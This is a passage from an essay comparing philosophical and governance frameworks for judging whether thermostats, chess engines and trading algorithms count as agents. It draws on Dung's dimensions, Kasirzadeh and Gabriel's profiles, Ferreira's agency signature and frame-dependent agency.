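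*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a framework for comparing very different kinds of minds, rejects the intuition that thermostats can't have goals. It argues that complex goals evolved from simpler ones, so there must be a minimal case, and that circuits that keep a quantity steady are an ideal candidate for this "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This is a good reason not to dismiss thermostats merely because they are simple, but it doesn't show that they have goals. Goal pursuit could have evolved from feedback like a thermostat's without that feedback being goal pursuit, just as birds evolved from animals that couldn't fly.

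Dung gives intuition a limited role, which seems reasonable. He wants an account of agency to stay close to established usage, but accepts departures that bring large enough theoretical benefits. He usually prefers scientific and philosophical usage to everyday usage when they conflict. On this view, the intuition about the rock counts strongly against a test that classifies it as an agent, because calling the rock an agent has no benefit, while the intuition about the thermostat counts much less.

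### Choosing a test by its purpose

A rival market maker, a judge and an official responsible for the safety of an exchange might each ask whether B2C2's program is an agent.

The rival wants to predict the program's next orders but can't see its code. Her best method may be to assume it is pursuing a market maker's profit, so the behavioral test suits her purpose, and for her the program is an agent.

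A judge ruling on a trading algorithm's trades wants to know whose choices led to them. Philosophers often consider free will a precondition for moral responsibility, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) gives three conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative courses of action, and its actions must depend on its beliefs and desires. These conditions separate someone who plans a crime from a sleepwalker who causes harm.

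List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. We have no such reasons in the case of the 10-bitcoin price, because Boonen's reasons explain that price better than any choice by the program could. The judge can therefore treat the program as a tool, although the rival is right to treat it as an agent when predicting what it will do.

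The official wants to know what the program will do if the exchange closes a loophole, and the adaptation test is the most useful for this. B2C2's program would follow its old rules until someone changed them, while a program that was still learning might find another loophole. But a system can be dangerous without being an agent by this test, like the selling program in the Flash Crash. So the official also has to ask how much damage a program could do just by following its rules.

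The three verdicts don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. One person's verdict therefore shouldn't be used to answer another's question. For example, B2C2's program may count as an agent because rivals predict it best that way, but this doesn't show that it will look for a way around the new rule. That would follow only if it were also an agent in the sense of something that looks for ways around obstacles. A firm could also exploit the ambiguity by advertising its program as an agent and calling it a mere tool in court. The best protection is to state what the verdict is for and choose the test before anyone knows the result.

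Some purposes need more than one test. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires looking at both its architecture and its behavior. For example, a record of ordinary games shows how well a frozen chess network plays, but only its architecture shows that it couldn't take a new rule into account.

### Dung's five dimensions

Another option is to replace the verdict with a profile. Dung rates systems on five dimensions:

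- Goal-directedness is minimal if describing a system as having a goal helps to predict, understand or control it. It is high if the system chooses actions by calculating the value of their outcomes.
- Autonomy is minimal if the system can start acting without someone's prompt, and high if it also relies heavily on learning.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
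- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, and it counts only if the system has learned how one step helps with a later one.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, for which Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons.

Dung gives chess engines as an example of goal-directedness and reinforcement learning systems as an example of planning, but he does not rate these three systems in full, so the table applies his definitions rather than reporting his ratings. It assumes that the game engine is AlphaZero-style and uses search, and that the trading algorithm uses Q-learning and is still learning.

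| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess engine | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline | High | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal at most | Fairly high |
| Efficacy | High | Low | Intermediate |
| Planning | None | High | Minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None |

The engine scores higher than the trader on goal-directedness because it evaluates outcomes, while the trader learned a value for each order. Psychologists test for this difference in animals by making an outcome less desirable. If a draw would be enough to win a tournament and someone changes the engine's scoring to value it as highly as a win, the engine can choose a drawing line on its next move. If a firm no longer wants profits from trades of a certain size, the trader has to make several such trades under a new reward before it stops making them.

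The thermostat rates high on efficacy because it heats a physical room without anyone's help, while the game engine changes only a board. The trading algorithm falls between them because it moves real money without human approval but doesn't act on physical objects.

Dung considers one system more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this test, none of the three systems ranks above either of the others. The engine scores higher than the thermostat on planning but lower on efficacy, and higher than the trader on goal-directedness but lower on autonomy. The trader scores higher than the thermostat on autonomy but lower on efficacy. The self-tuning controller does rank above the ordinary thermostat, since it learns and is otherwise much the same.

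Dung holds that planning adds to agency only if it is flexible. Oddly, this means that an engine with a hand-written evaluation function gets no credit for planning, however deeply it searches, while the trader gets some credit without looking ahead at all. But the engine is flexible in an important way, because it works out plans for positions its programmers never saw.

The condition also fits poorly with Dung's view that agency can have different origins. If programmers wrote exactly the evaluation function that another engine had learned, the two engines would work identically once learning stopped, yet only the one that had learned would get credit for planning. It would be simpler to rate look-ahead under planning, and to rate learning only under autonomy, where Dung already counts it.

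### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale runs from systems that can act only as someone dictates to systems that perform every task without oversight. Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to generating new goals without limit.

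One way to measure efficacy is to combine how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. In a "mediated" environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people.

| Effect on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

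Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate thermostats or trading programs, but a thermostat seems to score 3 on their scale because it has a limited effect on a physical environment. A chess engine probably scores 2 because it shares control of a simulated board with its opponent. Even complete control of the board would raise its score only to 3.

A trading program that places its own orders is hard to classify because a live market isn't a simulation, orders aren't physical objects, and nobody has to approve each trade. If we still call the market mediated and the program's effect intermediate, the program scores 3, the same as a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard these values only as initial guidance, and suggest that factors such as the speed and scale of a system's effects could improve them. Adding scale would help a great deal with trading programs.

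The efficacy scale is more useful for comparing different installations of the same program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that only recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions. The two might do the same calculations, so a profile of only the program's inner workings would miss the difference.

### Thresholds

A profile doesn't remove the need for yes-or-no decisions. If an exchange requires extra supervision for agents, its staff must decide whether the rule applies to each program, and they can't get the cutoff from the profile's ratings.

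Dung's account has its own threshold, because he holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent and scores zero on every other dimension. The thermostat's goal-directedness is borderline, so its profile is unstable. If the thermostat fell below the minimum, its efficacy score would drop from high to zero, even though it would heat the room just as well.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) also combines a profile with a threshold. Its "agency signature" records which features a system has, and an agent must have these five at least in part: lasting goals or commitments, perception of its situation, appraisal of how much the situation matters, selection of actions within limits, and feedback that changes its behavior. A thermostat lacks appraisal because it only compares the temperature with the setting. Ferreira therefore classifies it as a "delegated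 system", which works under someone's authority without being an agent.

A game-playing system that learned by playing against itself has all five features and answers to nobody, so Ferreira classifies it as an autonomous agent. By the same reasoning, a trading algorithm that learned in a similar way but worked for a firm would probably be a delegated agent. The selling program in the Flash Crash would be a delegated system, like the thermostat.

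Small differences can decide the result. Ferreira classifies a chatbot without lasting memory as a delegated system, and an assistant with memory and tools as an agent. In his scoring, the two differ only in appraisal, which is absent in the chatbot and partial in the assistant. His paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments, mainly about personal assistants that must decide when to interrupt someone. Appraisal clearly matters for such an assistant, but that is a weak reason to require it of a heating controller.

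Rules and safety arguments do need thresholds, but these don't have to be thresholds for agency. The exchange could require extra supervision for any program that changes its own policy while trading and places orders without human approval. This rule would cover the Q-learning trader but not B2C2's program, an adviser that only recommends trades, or a frozen trader that punishes its rivals. If the exchange's staff thought the rule should cover the frozen trader, they could change it without first deciding whether that trader was an agent. Many laws use thresholds this way, including minimum driving ages, which don't assume that people suddenly become good drivers on a particular birthday.

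### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from four conditions for agency, based on earlier work in philosophy, and argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each one. They call the set of four choices a "reference frame".

An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. If a person is using a stick, an observer can draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick. Similarly, an observer of a thermostat has to decide whether to include its designer.

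An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, but a wall doesn't seem to be the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a diagram includes, and Abel and colleagues rely on that acknowledgment here.

The third condition is that an agent must have goals. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and point out that one could describe this as its goal. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome the same value fits any behavior, because every action is then equally good. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for short descriptions.

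Finally, an agent must adapt, and the observer has to choose which changes count as adaptation. A chess network with frozen weights adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for choosing moves has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to select a frame, though they mention usefulness for prediction and explanation as a possible criterion. Their examples show that an observer has to choose, but not that all choices are equally good. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and may be moving at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the ground, but the speed relative to the ground is the one that matters when judging whether it is safe to jump off.

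Suppose a thermostat's dial is broken, and its output is "20 degrees" whatever the owner selects. Saying that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that its output is stuck. If a frame counts this as a goal, almost anything would have a goal in that frame, and calling a system an "agent" would convey almost no information. A useful frame has to exclude some systems. Observers should also choose the frame before they know the verdict, just as they should with the domain in which a chess engine has a goal.

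Some comparisons hold in several frames. The ordinary thermostat adapts to a reversed heater only if we count its designers as part of the system, and in that frame the self-tuning controller adapts too. We can therefore call the self-tuning controller at least as adaptive as the thermostat without settling which frame is best.

List suggests a way to keep the idea that agency is real. A driving license is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. Similarly, if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, that may be evidence that it is one without being what makes it one. Two observers could then disagree about a system because one has better evidence.

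When tests of agency disagree, one could change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. A year of temperature readings might suggest that a thermostat is an agent, much as a license suggests that its owner can drive. Reversing the heater, so that switching it on cools the room, would check this directly, as a driving test does for a driver. However, someone would still have to decide which changes a system must handle to pass, just as someone decides what a driving test includes.

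### Opposite verdicts on thermostats and language models

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behavior is working. He argues that such organisms evolved because they can't be prepared for everything they might encounter. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI research could benefit from studying biological agents. He describes a series of qualitatively different and increasingly complex types of agent among the animals on the evolutionary line to humans.

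You On AI's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned summary of Tomasello's 2025 analysis, applies this view to machines. According to the summary, a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent because it compares the temperature with a target and acts by itself to reduce the difference, while current AI systems lack this ability, however sophisticated their computations. The thermostat fits the part of Tomasello's description about feedback, but it hardly decides how best to pursue its goal, so it could be at most a very simple case.

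Ferreira's verdicts are nearly the reverse. He denies that a thermostat is an agent but counts a chat assistant with memory and tools as one. Yet the two sides could agree about how each system works. The thermostat acts without a prompt but doesn't weigh how much anything matters, while the assistant does some weighing but acts only when someone prompts it.

Tomasello and Ferreira may disagree only about which property the word "agent" should mark. Tomasello's choice suits a theory of how animals regulate their own behavior, and Ferreira's suits the design of assistants that must judge when to act. Neither choice settles whether a trading algorithm that punishes its rivals would stop if punishment became unprofitable. Observers who use different frames could still disagree about that, and to find out they would have to change the market and watch what the algorithm does.
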